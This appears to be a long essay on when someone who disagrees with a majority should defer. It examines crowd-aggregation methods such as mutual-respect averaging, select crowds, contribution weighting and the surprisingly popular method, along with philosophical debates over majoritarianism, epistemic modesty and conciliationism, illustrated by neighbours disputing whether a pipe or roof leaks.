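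A later study gives the defence a little support. Joachim Horvath and Alex Wiegmann (2022), in *Intuitive Expertise in Moral Judgments*, tested expert ethicists and laypeople for five known biases. Some of the biases affected the ethicists too, but in some cases less strongly. This slight advantage might justify giving an ethicist's intuition somewhat more weight than a layperson's, but it is far too small to justify dismissing thousands of laypeople.

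Timothy Williamson argues in *Philosophical Expertise and the Burden of Proof* (2011) that critics should have to show that philosophical training, unlike training in other subjects, fails to improve people's judgment. In *Are Philosophers Expert Intuiters?* (2010), Jonathan Weinberg and colleagues had already given a reason to doubt that philosophical training improves judgment. Training produces reliable intuitions in fields where people find out whether they were right, as chess players do when they win or lose, but philosophers mostly find out whether other philosophers agree with them.

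Tests of stability also cannot show who is right. Suppose philosophers judge a case correctly 85% of the time in one order and 75% in the other, while laypeople do so 60% and 50% of the time. The order affects both groups equally, but the philosophers are much better judges. Someone who gave the same wrong answer every time would show no order effect. Schwitzgebel and Cushman have shown that the order of the cases sometimes leads philosophers to a wrong answer, since at least some of them would have answered differently if they had read the cases in the other order. To find out whether philosophers are right more often than other people, one would need to know whether it is permissible to push the man.

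## Ways of giving the crowd partial weight

People can combine opinions without weighting everyone equally or listening only to experts. Weighting each vote by the log-odds that the voter is right would work well if everyone's competence were known and their errors were independent. Since one rarely knows either, researchers have looked for methods that require less information. Select crowds and contribution weighting rely on past questions whose answers are now known. Lehrer and Wagner's averaging and the surprisingly popular method use only what people say now, so they can be applied even to questions with no answer key, such as the trolley problem.

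### Averaging by mutual respect

Keith Lehrer and Carl Wagner set out their method in *Rational Consensus in Science and Society* (1981). Each member of a group gives an estimate, such as a credence, and divides a total weight of 1 among all members, including themselves, according to how much they trust each person's judgment. Everyone then replaces their estimate with their own weighted average of all estimates. The group repeats this step with the same weights until the estimates agree.

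Suppose Ana tries this with two of her neighbours, Bruno and Carmen. The table shows the weights they assign and their credences that the pipe is leaking.

| | Weight on Ana | Weight on Bruno | Weight on Carmen | Credence at the start | After one round | After two rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.80 | 0.58 | 0.54 |
| Bruno | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.30 | 0.48 | 0.52 |
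| Carmen | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.20 | 0.46 | 0.51 |

Ana's credence after one round is 0.6 × 0.80 + 0.2 × 0.30 + 0.2 × 0.20, or 0.58. With further rounds, all three credences approach 0.525, the weighted average of the starting credences with a weight of 0.5 for Ana and 0.25 for each of the others. Golub and Jackson (2007), in *Naïve Learning in Social Networks and the Wisdom of Crowds*, call each person's final weight their influence, and explain that influential people are those whom other influential people trust. Ana therefore cannot determine her influence alone, because 0.2 of her 0.5 comes from Bruno's and Carmen's trust in her.

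Now suppose Bruno and Carmen decide Ana is not worth listening to, and each splits the 0.4 weight they gave her equally between the two of them. If Ana still gives each of them 0.2, all three end up at 0.25, and her original opinion has no influence. If she also gives them no weight, she stays at 0.80 while they settle at 0.25. The lecture *Is Rational Disagreement Possible?* (2014) quotes Lehrer as saying that people who respect only each other form "a separate and distinct community". They can still reach agreement with outsiders if a chain of trust connects them. If Bruno moves just 0.01 of his own weight to Ana, and she again gives each of them 0.2, the group will eventually agree on about 0.26, although Carmen still gives Ana no weight directly.

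The method therefore can't settle a dispute in which both sides dismiss each other, and when only one side does so, that side's view becomes the consensus. People can also pull the consensus toward their own view by giving others less weight without dismissing them entirely. Starting from the original weights, Ana could raise the consensus from 0.525 to 0.69 by increasing her weight on herself to 0.9 and giving the others 0.05 each.

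Lehrer argues that people who refuse to average are dogmatic, because giving others no weight amounts to assuming that there is "no chance that one is mistaken". Martini, Sprenger and Colyvan (2012), in *Resolving Disagreement Through Mutual Respect*, reply that this argument applies only to people who have already accepted the model. Someone could take others seriously but combine the opinions differently, for example with a geometric average. They also question repeating the averaging. After one round, Ana has already taken Bruno's opinion into account. In the second she learns only that he has moved towards her, which is no further evidence about the pipe.

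One could instead use different weights in each round. The first set might measure how well people judge leaks, the second how well they recognise good judges of leaks, and the third how well they recognise people who can do that. Martini and colleagues doubt that anyone can make such assessments beyond the first few levels. They also cite research in which people's perceived expertise usually did not correlate positively with their performance. They think the method works better for matters of preference, such as where a group of friends should have dinner, because the weights can then represent how much the friends care about pleasing one another.

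Averaging credences also ignores the number of people who agree. If three people start from even odds and each reaches a credence of 0.7 from separate evidence, their combined evidence supports a credence of about 0.93. Lehrer and Wagner's method leaves them at 0.7, and would do the same for a thousand people.

Giving the crowd partial weight works better for estimates of a quantity. Golub and Jackson consider large groups whose members start with independent estimates that are right on average. They prove that the consensus approaches the truth as the group grows only if the influence of the most influential person shrinks towards zero. Suppose everyone else gives a leader 10% of their weight and the leader keeps 90% of his own for himself. His first guess then makes up half of the final consensus, however large the group is.

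### Select crowds

Albert Mannes, Jack Soll and Richard Larrick (2014) proposed a simpler method in *The Wisdom of Select Crowds*. It ranks people by their accuracy on past questions and averages the estimates of the best few, usually about five. Huang, Broomell and Golman describe this in *Getting More Wisdom from the Crowd* as giving the best judges equal weights and everyone else a weight of zero. The method resembles the philosopher Nick Beckstead's advice to follow a trusted group, except that it selects the group by past accuracy.

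Averaging only the best five of 50 judges can be more accurate than averaging all 50 if their errors are correlated. Suppose the best five each have an error variance of 50 and the others each have one of 100. If all their errors are independent, the variance is about 2 for the average of the whole crowd and 10 for the average of the best five, so it is better to include everyone. But if any two people's errors have a correlation of 0.3, the variances are about 30 for the whole crowd and 22 for the best five. The other 45 now add little new information, because they mostly repeat errors that the five also make. A single top judge is worse than either group, with a variance of 50.

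Mannes and colleagues tested select crowds in simulations and on 90 existing data sets, and found that five knowledgeable judges gave very accurate answers in a wide range of settings. In Duke Fuqua's *Are Crowds Wiser Than Individuals?*, Soll says the strategy is meant for large groups, of perhaps 30 to 100 people. In *The Wisdom of Smaller, Smarter Crowds*, Daniel Goldstein, Preston McAfee and Siddharth Suri similarly found that small crowds chosen in advance for their past success beat the larger crowd, using data from a fantasy football game in which millions of people pick English Premier League players.

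Researchers still disagree about how many judges to keep. *Boosting wisdom of the crowd for medical image annotation* notes that in the fantasy football data, performance fell as the crowd grew, although using more than one expert still helped. The method also depends on the past questions being similar to the new one. With only a short record, ten people who did well on last year's questions by luck look the same as ten good judges.

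### Counting what the crowd would lose

A good record can also be uninformative because the questions were easy. Budescu and Chen (2014), in *Identifying Expertise to Extract the Wisdom of Crowds*, therefore measure how much better the crowd does with a person than without them. They score the crowd's average forecast on each past event, remove one person, and score the average again. The difference, averaged over all the events the person forecast, is that person's *contribution*. For a new event, they drop everyone with a negative contribution and weight the others in proportion to their contributions.

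Their score runs from 0 to 100. For a yes-or-no event it is

100 × (1 − (1 − m)²)

where m is the average probability that the crowd gave to what actually happened. Suppose that in an earlier dispute Ana gave a leaking pipe a probability of 0.9, Bruno and Carmen each gave it 0.3, and workers then found a leaking pipe. The average was 0.5, which scores 75. Without Ana it would have been 0.3, which scores 51, so her contribution was +24. Without Bruno it would have been 0.6, which scores 84, so his contribution was −9. If the workers had found a leaking roof instead, Ana's contribution would have been −16 and Bruno's +11. If all three had given the same forecast, each of their contributions would have been zero, however accurate it was.

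This makes the method especially relevant to someone who disagrees with a majority. Dissenters gain or lose a lot depending on whether they are right, and they get no credit for knowing what everyone else knew.

Budescu and Chen tested contribution weighting on volunteers who forecast current events on a website. They used 104 events and the 420 people who had forecast at least ten of them, and calculated the weights for each event using only the other events. The plain average of all 420 people scored 83.7. Contribution weighting, which kept about 220 people, scored 88.3, closing 28% of the gap to a perfect score. Keeping the same people but weighting them equally closed 17% of the gap, so most of the gain came from choosing whom to keep. Weighting all 420 people by their own past scores did worse than the plain average, at 77.4, and weighting only the top 220 this way scored 80.1. These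 results are a reason to be careful about trusting past records, though they don't directly test averaging the best five.

They then predicted 90 new events, updating the weights as each result came in. The average score rose from 83.6 to 87.9, and the method beat the plain average on 71 of the 90 events. They report a 39% improvement, though the rise in average score closes only about 26% of the gap to 100. On the 16 economic events, the score fell from 83.7 to 78.6.

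A second study used professional economists' forecasts for the European Central Bank between 1999 and 2011. For inflation, contribution weighting raised the average score from 57.9 to 61.0. But no weighting can do much when hardly anyone in the crowd knows the answer. For economic growth, it raised the score only from 53.4 to 54.5, still below the 57.2 that giving every range of growth the same probability would have scored.

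The inflation forecasts also supported the idea of select crowds. Scores were highest, at 62.6, when Budescu and Chen averaged the six people with the largest contributions. With fewer than three people, scores fell below that of the plain average of the whole crowd. They found the number six by comparing different sizes on the same data, so the best number might be different for another set of forecasts.

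Both of these methods give some people no weight, which may sound like the dismissal that the crowd's defenders object to, but the people excluded can keep making forecasts. In Budescu and Chen's updating version, they regain weight if their contributions become positive. Some of the economists moved in and out of the group as conditions changed.

### The answer that beats its prediction

Many disputes have no past results to go on. *A solution to the single-question crowd wisdom problem* (Prelec, Seung and McCoy, 2017) proposes a method that works on a single question. Each person answers it and predicts what share of the others will give each answer. The method selects the *surprisingly popular* answer, whose actual share of the vote is larger than its average predicted share.

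The main example is the question of whether Philadelphia is the capital of Pennsylvania. Most people say yes because they know Philadelphia is a large, historic city in that state. The capital is Harrisburg. People who know this tend to expect most others to get it wrong, whereas people who don't know it expect nearly everyone to agree with them.

Suppose that 90% of people would say yes if Philadelphia were the capital, and 60% say yes given that it isn't. Everyone knows these two figures, but before consulting their own memory they consider the two possibilities equally likely. A person whose memory says yes should then be 60% confident that Philadelphia is the capital, and should predict that 0.6 × 90% + 0.4 × 60%, or 78%, will say yes. A person whose memory says no should be only 20% confident that it is the capital, and should predict 66%. Out of 100 people, 60 say yes and 40 say no,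 so the average prediction is

0.6 × 78% + 0.4 × 66% = 73.2%

Only 60% say yes, which is less than predicted, so the method selects "no". If Philadelphia were the capital, 90% would say yes, more than the average prediction of 76.8%, so the method would select "yes". A majority says yes in both cases, but the surprisingly popular answer is right in both.

Asking people how confident they are is not always enough to identify the correct answer. Prelec and colleagues describe two questions on which two-thirds of people say yes with a confidence of 2/3, and the rest say no with a confidence of 5/6. The correct answer is no to the first question and yes to the second. Any rule that uses only votes and confidence must give the same answer to both, so it gets one wrong. People's predictions of how others will answer differ between the two questions, because people know that "yes" is a common answer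 to the first whether or not it is true, and a less common answer to the second.

The method corrects for an error that people expect others to make. It is related to the likelihood ratio for dissent, since an answer that people would give in any case should count for little. But the correction comes from both sides' predictions, so nobody has to work out that ratio or say which side is uninformed.

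Prelec and colleagues tested the method on 490 items, including American state capitals, general knowledge, skin lesions that dermatologists classified as benign or malignant, and the prices of artworks. The method made 21.3% fewer errors than simple majority vote. On the 290 items for which they measured confidence, it made 35.8% fewer errors than majority vote and 24.2% fewer than votes weighted by confidence.

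The art prices show how a majority can do worse than its members. Most works sell for less than $30,000, so people who are unsure sensibly guess low. The average art professional had a 30% chance of putting a $100,000 work above $30,000, but a majority of the professionals did so only 10% of the time. Each of them had allowed for the rarity of expensive art, so counting their votes included that same fact once per person. The surprisingly popular method in effect accepted a high price once about 25% of people had voted for it.

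### Where surprising popularity misleads

The gains varied widely between topics. The method cut errors by 48% on state capitals but only 14% on general knowledge, where people mostly predicted close votes and so left little room for surprises. Prelec and colleagues calculate that a study with 50 questions and 30 people would often be too small to show a significant advantage even if the theory were exactly right.

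*Testing the ability of the surprisingly popular method to predict NFL games* (Lee, Danileiko and Vi, 2018) applied the method to the winners of 256 American football games. These questions are harder because nobody knows the result in advance and there is no informed minority like the people who have heard of Harrisburg. Lee and colleagues later corrected a coding error that had affected their results for participants who called themselves extremely knowledgeable, so the original figures for that group are unreliable. Ranking questions are difficult because five options have 120 possible orders, and nobody can predict how many people will choose each one. *Surprisingly Popular Voting Recovers Rankings, Surprisingly!* (2021) therefore has people predict only the others' top choice or a single ranking.

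A more serious weakness is that an answer can be surprisingly popular just because most people have never met anyone who believes it. Suppose that 20 people out of 1,000 belong to a sect that teaches that the world will end next year. The other 980 expect 1% of people to believe this, and the members expect 5%. The average prediction is about 1.1% and the actual share is 2%, so the sect's answer wins. The theory assumes that people know roughly how common each answer would be if it were true and if it were false, but here the 980 have simply underestimated the size of the sect.

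Ana could benefit from the same mistake. If her nine neighbours expect 95% of the owners to blame the roof and she expects 80%, the average prediction is 93.5%. The actual share is only 90%, so the pipe wins even though the owners voted nine to one against it. Without Ana's ballot, the roof would have had 100% of the vote, more than the predicted 95%, and would have won. The theory's guarantees are for large groups, and in a group of ten one unexpected dissenter can decide the result.

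People can also manipulate the method by lying about their predictions. In the Philadelphia example, if 17 of the 60 people who say yes predict that nobody else will, the average prediction falls from 73.2% to just under 60%, and "yes" wins. *Wisdom of the Crowd Voting* (2021) points out that the original method assumes people don't answer strategically, and proposes a voting mechanism meant to make honesty worthwhile. Prelec and colleagues suggest paying people by a scoring rule, the Bayesian truth serum, which rewards accurate predictions and surprisingly popular answers. Such payments should work for a quiz, but they are less likely to work on an owner who would have to pay thousands for a new pipe.

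### Agreeing on a rule before the dispute

When each side thinks the other is uninformed, neither will let the other choose the weights, but they may still agree on a rule before they know whom it will favour. Suppose Ana and her neighbours agree in January to each write down a forecast before every repair, and to use contribution weights in future disputes. When a damp patch appears the following winter, the weights are already fixed. The rule might give Ana more weight than all nine neighbours together, or none. Either way, they can decide how much her opinion counts without assuming that the pipe is leaking.

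Drawing lots would be just as impartial, so the rule must also pick out people who are likely to be right. Whether it does depends on which past cases go into the record. Ana would do well if most of them were blocked drains, but the neighbours might do better if most were storm damage. Even closely related subjects can need different records. Among Budescu and Chen's economists, 41% improved the crowd's forecasts of either inflation or growth but made the other worse. Someone who chooses the cases after the dispute has begun can pick ones that give their preferred side the better record.

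A forecaster could also earn a high weight honestly and then lie about the one question in which they have a stake. Slides from the Good Judgment Project, a forecasting research programme, describe contribution weighting as robust to dishonest forecasters, and repeated lies would lower a person's weight. But the weight falls only after the results come in, and by then the owners may have replaced the roof.

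Disputes about God or the trolley problem may never produce results to check opinions against. People could still use Lehrer and Wagner's averaging, but believers and atheists could each give the other side no weight. Prelec and colleagues recommend their method for questions that nobody can verify, such as what would have happened under a different policy, though they could test it only on questions with known answers. Suppose people were asked whether God exists and how many others would say yes. If belief were less common than they predicted, the method would select atheism. But people would make the same wrong prediction if their neighbours kept quiet about their doubts, whether or not those doubts were justified.

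## Taking majority opinion as the default

In most disputes, nobody has kept a record of past cases or agreed on a rule in advance. Someone who disagrees with most people must then either start from their own opinion and ask whether the majority gives them reason to change it, or start from the majority's opinion and ask whether they have good enough reason to depart from it.

When people have good figures for how reliable everyone is, it makes no difference whether they start from their own opinion or the majority's. Given the management company's file, Ana's credence in the pipe comes to 0.78 whether she counts her own opinion first or her neighbours'. The starting point matters when people have to guess those figures, because they tend to guess in their own favour.

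### Finney's bell curve

In *Philosophical Majoritarianism*, the programmer Hal Finney argues for starting with the majority opinion. He admits that he is biased and overconfident, and bad at noticing it. He thinks that on most issues the average opinion of humanity will be a better guide to the truth than his own judgment. He would depart from it only for very strong reasons, and he does not count the fact that his own opinion seems sound to him as one of them.

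Finney supports this by picturing opinions on an issue as a bell curve, with the truth somewhere to one side of the peak. Some people are closer to the truth than the peak is, so they would do worse by adopting the average opinion. Finney claims that these people always make up less than half of the curve, and infers that people on average improve their estimates by adopting the majority's.

He is right about bell curves. Suppose people's guesses at the length of a bridge average 100 metres, with a standard deviation of 20, and the bridge is 110 metres long. Anyone who guessed between 100 and 120 metres beat the average, which is about 34% of people. If the bridge is 140 metres long, almost 50% beat the average. The share can't exceed 50%, because anyone who beats the average guessed on the same side of it as the truth, and only half of the guesses are on that side.

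This reasoning works for any symmetric spread of opinion. It also works for the median, or middle guess, because at most half of any group can beat it. But it can fail for the mean. If nine people guess 0, one guesses 100 and the truth is 0, the mean is 10 and nine of the ten people beat it.

When opinions are lopsided, Finney's conclusion still holds for the mean, although his premise can fail. Adopting the mean never increases a group's average error, even when it makes most members worse off. In the ten-person example, the errors average 10, which is also the error of the mean. His premise is safe for the median, but adopting the median can increase the average error. If six people guess 0, four guess 10 and the truth is 10, only four people are more accurate than the median of 0, but adopting it would raise the average error from 6 to 10.

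On a yes-or-no question, the people who disagree with a majority are always fewer than half, so the premise is trivially true and doesn't show how often majorities are right. People also can't tell from the picture which part of the curve they are in. A Russian speaker should not adopt the world's average guess at what a Russian word means, and Finney would presumably count knowing Russian as a strong reason not to.

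### What to average, and over whom

The economist Robin Hanson welcomed Finney's proposal but listed fifteen questions about it in *Challenges of Majoritarianism*, some of them about arithmetic. Suppose half of a group gives a claim a 50% probability and the other half gives it 0.01%. The ordinary average is 25%, but the geometric average (the square root of the product of the two odds) comes to about 1%. Finney's rule does not specify which of these is the majority's opinion.

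A majoritarian also has to decide what counts as an opinion, since people may say one thing and act as if they believed another, or change their answer when the question is reworded. If opinion has been moving steadily in one direction, a majoritarian could follow the current average or a forecast of the future one. Hanson also asks what to do when the majority's opinion serves its own interests, such as the view that majorities should enslave minorities.

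The remaining questions are about whose opinions to count, and how much. Hanson asks about babies, people in the past and future, and people who don't seem to understand the question. He also asks whether education should give someone more weight, and what to do when the average contradicts the obvious experts. A majoritarian who leaves out people who misunderstand the question is discounting them as uninformed, and needs the same kind of grounds as Ana does. Asking the majority whom to leave out would not help, because the majoritarian would first have to decide whom to ask.

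In practice, though, most people would defer to a cardiologist about heart disease. A majoritarian can follow the majority in this, and some of Finney's successors have based their rules on such deference.

### Deferring to better judges

Gregory Lewis, a doctor who has worked on biological risks, defends a demanding rule he calls epistemic modesty. Under this rule, people should give their own conviction no more weight than that of any equally good judge, and they should give more weight to the opinions of better judges. In his example, Adam and Beatrice are equally good at identifying trees. Adam is 80% confident that a tree is an oak, and Beatrice is 40% confident. An onlooker who knows nothing about trees should settle on 60%, and Lewis thinks Adam and Beatrice should too. Adam's 80% already reflects his reasons, so if he moves back up from 60% because of them, he counts them twice.

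Lewis accepts that splitting the difference is only a rough guide, and repeats a counterexample from Finney. Two coins have both landed heads. One person sees the first coin and another sees the second, and each reports a probability of 1/2 that both are heads. The average is also 1/2, but either person would have reported 0 after seeing tails, so the reports let both be certain that both coins are heads.

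For most real questions, Lewis recommends finding the people most likely to know, believing them if they agree, and not being confident of any answer if they don't. A student in a first economics course may learn a simple argument that minimum wages destroy jobs, and conclude that people who support them don't understand economics. But 38 economists in a poll were about evenly divided on whether a higher minimum wage would make it harder for low-skilled workers to find jobs. These economists all know the simple argument, and they probably also know something the student doesn't.

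Lewis holds that someone who wants to discount the experts as biased must explain why they themselves are better placed to judge. Political bias may affect economists, but it affects amateurs too, and amateurs know less economics. Even if only the experts were biased, they might still be right more often than their critic.

This rule protects experts much better than it protects ordinary majorities. Lewis gives the existence of God a credence of about 0.1, although most people believe in God. He largely discounts believers because they did not form their beliefs independently, and philosophers of religion because believers are more likely to take up the subject. Both reasons are fair, but he had to judge for himself how far to discount each group. He admits that such adjustments make it easy to reach the answer one already preferred.

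Nick Beckstead starts with the common sense of a broad group of people whom many others would recognise as trustworthy. As a rough guide, he suggests the top tenth of people educated at leading universities. He treats their common sense as a prior, which evidence can change, and defers to what they *would* believe if they had one's evidence and were trying to be accurate. One may therefore depart from their present opinion for reasons that would persuade them, and Beckstead recommends testing this by trying to persuade some of them. Winning a debate is not enough, because a skilled creationist could easily defeat a schoolchild in an argument about evolution without giving the child a good reason to change their mind.

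Beckstead also thinks people's conclusions often deserve more trust than their explanations. He retells a story about healers in Java who treated night blindness by dripping the juice of lightly roasted lamb's liver into a child's eyes. Visiting researchers couldn't see how this would help until they noticed that the healers then fed the liver to the child. Liver is rich in vitamin A, and a lack of vitamin A causes night blindness. Anyone who dismissed the healers as uninformed after hearing their explanation would have rejected a working cure.

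Ana could use the management company's file under Beckstead's rule, because any sensible outsider would accept it. Her apprenticeship alone would persuade fewer people that her opinion should outweigh those of nine neighbours. The rule's weak point is that hypothetical agreement counts, so someone who has failed to persuade anyone can always imagine a fairer audience. Beckstead concedes that the rule helps less with religion and politics, where few people are willing to listen with the aim of being accurate.

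### Keeping two credences

If everyone deferred to everyone else, the majority's opinion would soon be worth little. In *Should Agents Be Immodest?*, Daoust imagines a permanent jury of 99 people who see the same evidence, reason about it in different ways and vote without discussion. If each juror is independently right 60% of the time, the majority will be far more reliable than any of them, as in Condorcet's theorem, so every juror should trust the majority's method more than their own. But if the jurors voted one after another and each copied the majority of earlier votes, they would all repeat the first juror's vote, and the jury would be right only 60% of the time.

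A juror working alone could in theory go through all 99 ways of reasoning, but Daoust calculates that this would take 495 minutes at five minutes each. He concludes that jurors may reasonably keep using a method they know to be inferior, since the better method exists only because they use the inferior one.

Partial deference causes a subtler problem by giving some opinions extra weight. Suppose three people judge a stain independently, and Ana puts the probability that the pipe caused it at 0.8, Bruno at 0.3 and Carmen at 0.2. The average is 0.43. But if Bruno hears Ana first, moves to 0.55 and reports only that, Carmen will average 0.8, 0.55 and 0.2 and get 0.52, unknowingly counting Ana's opinion one and a half times.

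Lewis's remedy is to keep two credences. A private impression is how likely the claim seems from one's own reading of the evidence, and an all-things-considered credence also accounts for what everyone else thinks. People should normally act on their all-things-considered credence but tell others their private impression, so that each person's reading of the evidence is counted only once. They should also say which one they are reporting, or others may think them insincere when they act against the view they have just defended.

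Lewis finds this attitude in the economist Scott Sumner, who develops his own theories in the hope of nudging his profession towards the truth. But Sumner says that if he were made dictator, he should carry out the policy most economists favour, because from the outside he sees no reason to prefer his view to his rivals'. Similarly, without the file, Ana could hold a credence of 0.4 in the pipe and still tell her neighbours that it looks like a pipe to her and keep arguing that someone should open the ceiling.

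### Yudkowsky's case against modesty

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on rationality and artificial intelligence, thinks that rules like these make people ignore evidence about themselves. In his view, a modest person judges their own reliability by that of people who *think* they reason well, which is not very high. But he thinks someone who has studied probability and practised correcting particular biases has more evidence about their own reliability, and should use all of it.

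He illustrates the mistake with dreams. Suppose that a third of the moments at which people believe they are awake occur in dreams. Someone with only this belief to go on should be two-thirds confident of being awake. But waking experience is more detailed and steady than dreams usually are, and someone who is awake has this evidence even though dreamers fail to notice the difference.

Yudkowsky also answers the complaint that any crank could say the same. Programmers say that no programming language makes it difficult to write bad programs. Similarly, he thinks cranks could misuse any advice about reasoning, so trying to find advice they couldn't misuse will only take good methods away from people who would use them well.

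Yudkowsky once asked a defender of modesty why they did not believe in God when most people do, and the defender replied, in effect, "Just no." Yudkowsky argues that if people can overrule the majority on that question, they have already allowed themselves to decide when to trust their own reasoning. This is a good objection to simply following the majority. It is weaker against Lewis, who gives reasons for discounting believers, although he too must use his own judgment to apply them.

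Yudkowsky does defer to particular people. He and his colleague Anna Salamon once disagreed about how to teach people to ignore sunk costs (costs they can no longer recover). She wanted to improvise a class and see what happened. He spent about two months helping to write a careful script, which failed. He became much more hesitant to disagree with her after that, because she had heard his reasons, kept her view, and been right. He argues that modesty would not have helped, since there was no majority to follow and he had the more impressive record at the time. One could reply that a modest person would have asked an experienced teacher.

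The dream example shows that a mistaken person's confidence need not undermine someone else's. But vivid detail is good evidence of being awake because it is much more common in waking life than in dreams. Knowing about biases is good evidence that a dissenter is right only if people who know about them are right more often when they disagree with a majority. In experiments on the bias blind spot, people who considered themselves unusually free of a bias usually showed no less of it.

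Yudkowsky says he would take modesty very seriously if its advocates began to outperform him and others. Lewis wants the same kind of evidence from modesty's critics. He thinks the best contrarians are right more often than chance but wrong more often than not. The two disagree about whether anyone can reliably tell in advance when the experts have failed, and neither has published a count of such attempts that would settle the question.

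### Beliefs tied to other beliefs

Pettit (2006), in *When to Defer to Majority Testimony — and When Not*, defends a position between these two. Suppose you saw a car go through a red light, but most of the other bystanders, who were just as well placed, say the light was green. Pettit thinks you should accept that it was green. But suppose you believe that abortion is gravely wrong, and most of the people you consider equally intelligent, informed and impartial disagree. He thinks you should not change your mind just because they outnumber you. Since he assumes everyone is an equally good judge, his argument would let someone resist a majority without calling anybody uninformed.

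Deferring to the majority about abortion differs from deferring about the colour of a traffic light because a view about abortion is connected to many more of your other beliefs. If you change only that view, it will clash with the rest. If you also defer on every connected question, you may contradict yourself, because the majority's views can be inconsistent even when each member's views are consistent.

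Suppose three neighbours disagree about another damp patch. Ana thinks that only the pipe leaks, Carmen thinks that only the roof leaks, and Bruno thinks that both do. There is then a majority for the view that the pipe leaks (Ana and Bruno), for the view that the roof leaks (Bruno and Carmen), and for the view that they don't both leak (Ana and Carmen). Dario, who had thought it was condensation, can't consistently accept all three.

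He could defer on one question and then adjust his other beliefs to fit. He will conclude that only the pipe leaks if he starts with the pipe, and that only the roof leaks if he starts with the roof. Pettit objects that the resulting beliefs would depend on which question happened to come up first. In *No Testimonial Route to Consensus* (2006), Pettit holds that every strategy of deferring to majorities faces serious problems, even when Condorcet's theorem applies.

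Deferring only to large majorities is safer. If 70% of people think that the pipe leaks and 70% think that the roof leaks, at least 40% must think that both do. At most 60% can deny that both leak, so someone who defers only to majorities of at least 70% will not contradict himself here. The majority needed to avoid contradiction rises with the number of connected claims. If ten claims can't all be true, each consistent person must reject at least one, so the claims can't all have more than 90% support.

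Pettit's problem depends on his assumption that people must either accept or reject each claim. If Dario averages the three neighbours' credences, he will give the pipe a probability of 2/3, the roof 2/3, and both together 1/3. These figures are consistent, so he can move a long way towards his neighbours' views without the contradictions that Pettit describes.

It is also odd to protect a belief because it is connected to many others. In one of Pettit's own examples, a person who believes in intelligent design finds that most of their equals accept evolution. On his account, the person should not switch sides because of this. A conspiracy theorist's beliefs support one another at least as closely, but that does not make them more likely to be true. Pettit gives a good reason to work through the consequences before changing a central belief, but he does not show that the majority's opinion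 is no evidence against it.

### Does the rule tell people to drop it?

Critics of majoritarianism reply that most people reject it. If Finney follows the majority on this question too, he should stop being a majoritarian.

Finney has two answers. First, people follow the crowd more than they admit, especially on practical matters of survival, so their behaviour supports his view even if their stated opinions do not. Second, he may have good reason to trust himself on this one question. Overconfidence is the main bias he worries about, and an overconfident person is unlikely to invent a rule against trusting their own judgment. This rules out overconfidence but not other biases, such as a taste for surprising theories.

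Hanson doubts that most people really disagree with Finney. Even people who think they are better judges than average should accept that an average person does better by adopting the average opinion. If they think Finney is average, they should agree that he is right to adopt it. This argument is ingenious, but it would leave each of them free to ignore the majority themselves.

Even if most people do reject majoritarianism, Finney would not have to abandon it. Suppose the arguments alone would make him 90% confident in the rule, but only 10% of people accept it. If he were sure that the rule was right, he would lower his confidence to 10%, and if he were sure that it was wrong, he would stay at 90%. Weighting these two figures by his confidence in the rule gives a stable answer of 50%, which would leave him with serious doubts about it.

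Philosophers have discussed the same problem for conciliatory views, on which people should lose confidence when equally good judges disagree with them. In *Conciliatory reasoning, self-defeat, and abstract argumentation*, Knoks describes someone who holds such a view and believes in free will. Her friend Milo, a metaphysician, denies that we have free will, and her friend Evelyn, an epistemologist, rejects conciliation. Under the conciliatory view, she should give up her belief in free will because Milo disagrees with it. But she should also give up the view itself because Evelyn disagrees with it, and then Milo's disagreement no longer seems to matter. The view therefore seems to imply both that she should give up her belief in free will and that she need not.

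Elga (2010), in *How to disagree about how to disagree*, concludes that a fully conciliatory view is incoherent. He recommends conciliating about many other matters but not about disagreement itself. To answer the charge of special pleading, he imagines that the magazine *Consumer Reports* rates itself the best consumer magazine. A picky reader complains that the magazine does not apply its usual standards to itself. But if it recommended a rival's ratings over its own, nobody could consistently follow its advice. Elga thinks that a rule for forming beliefs likewise cannot be followed consistently if it recommends a rival rule over itself.

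Blessenohl, in *Self-Exempting Conciliationism is Arbitrary*, is not convinced by the exemption, and Christensen (2026), in *Thoroughly Modest Believing*, explains why it is troubling. Philosophers arrive at theories of disagreement by the same kind of thinking they use on Newcomb's Problem, so if the failures of other able philosophers are a reason for doubt about Newcomb's Problem, they are also a reason for doubt about theories of disagreement.

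Christensen's own answer is that people can rationally follow the rule even while doubting it. In his example, a student called Modini is 95% confident of one answer to Newcomb's Problem, but lowers her confidence to 75% when she learns that only about 70% of specialists accept it. She then meets some older students who hold that a rational person always trusts their own mind and ignores evidence of their own fallibility. She has reason to think they know more philosophy, so she comes to believe they are probably right about what is rational. But she keeps her confidence at 75%, even though she now thinks this is irrational.

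Christensen doesn't think Modini needs to defend herself by saying that she would rather be accurate than rational. He finds that defense natural, but she may have no view, or a mistaken one, about what makes a credence accurate. Suppose a coin lands heads 60% of the time, and someone measures inaccuracy by the distance between a credence in heads and the truth, which is 1 for heads and 0 for tails. A credence of 0.6 then has an expected inaccuracy of 0.48, while certainty of heads has an expected inaccuracy of only 0.4. But 0.6 is still the rational credence, even for someone who accepts this measure.

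He thinks the important thing about a charge of irrationality is what someone can learn from it about their reasoning. If Modini learns that she is short of oxygen, she has reason to expect mistakes in her arithmetic, whatever she thinks about rationality. But learning that she has failed to trust her own mind gives her no information relevant to Newcomb's Problem.

This is a better answer than an exemption, but it depends on what the critics say. Modini's friends claim only that conciliation is irrational. If they had said that people who conciliate end up with more false beliefs, and she had reason to trust them about that, she would have to conciliate less. Knoks uses a formal model of reasoning to argue, similarly, that it can be perfectly reasonable to give up one's belief in conciliation and still conciliate about free will.

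Dixon's *No hope for conciliationism* (2024) rejects the existing replies to the problem. Justin's *More Hope for Conciliationism* argues that a conciliatory view probably follows if evidence of one's own fallibility should affect one's beliefs at all. Gausselin's *Conciliationism and the Peer-Undermining Problem* describes a similar problem that he thinks most of the replies cannot solve.

### Are the two problems equally serious?

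The rule of dismissing everyone who disagrees with you also undermines itself, and its problem is worse. Majoritarianism can work in practice even if people doubt the theory, because adopting the majority's answer can make people right more often whether or not any of them believes in majoritarianism.

Dismissing other people's opinions has no such benefit. Its only use is to defend one's own opinion against them, and it can't do that for Ana if her neighbours could give the same reason for ignoring her.

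An exemption like Elga's would not help Ana. Everyone who follows his rule exempts the same claim, so their exemptions don't conflict. But if everyone exempted their own judgment from doubt, Ana would be entitled to keep blaming the pipe, and each of her neighbours would be entitled to keep blaming the roof.

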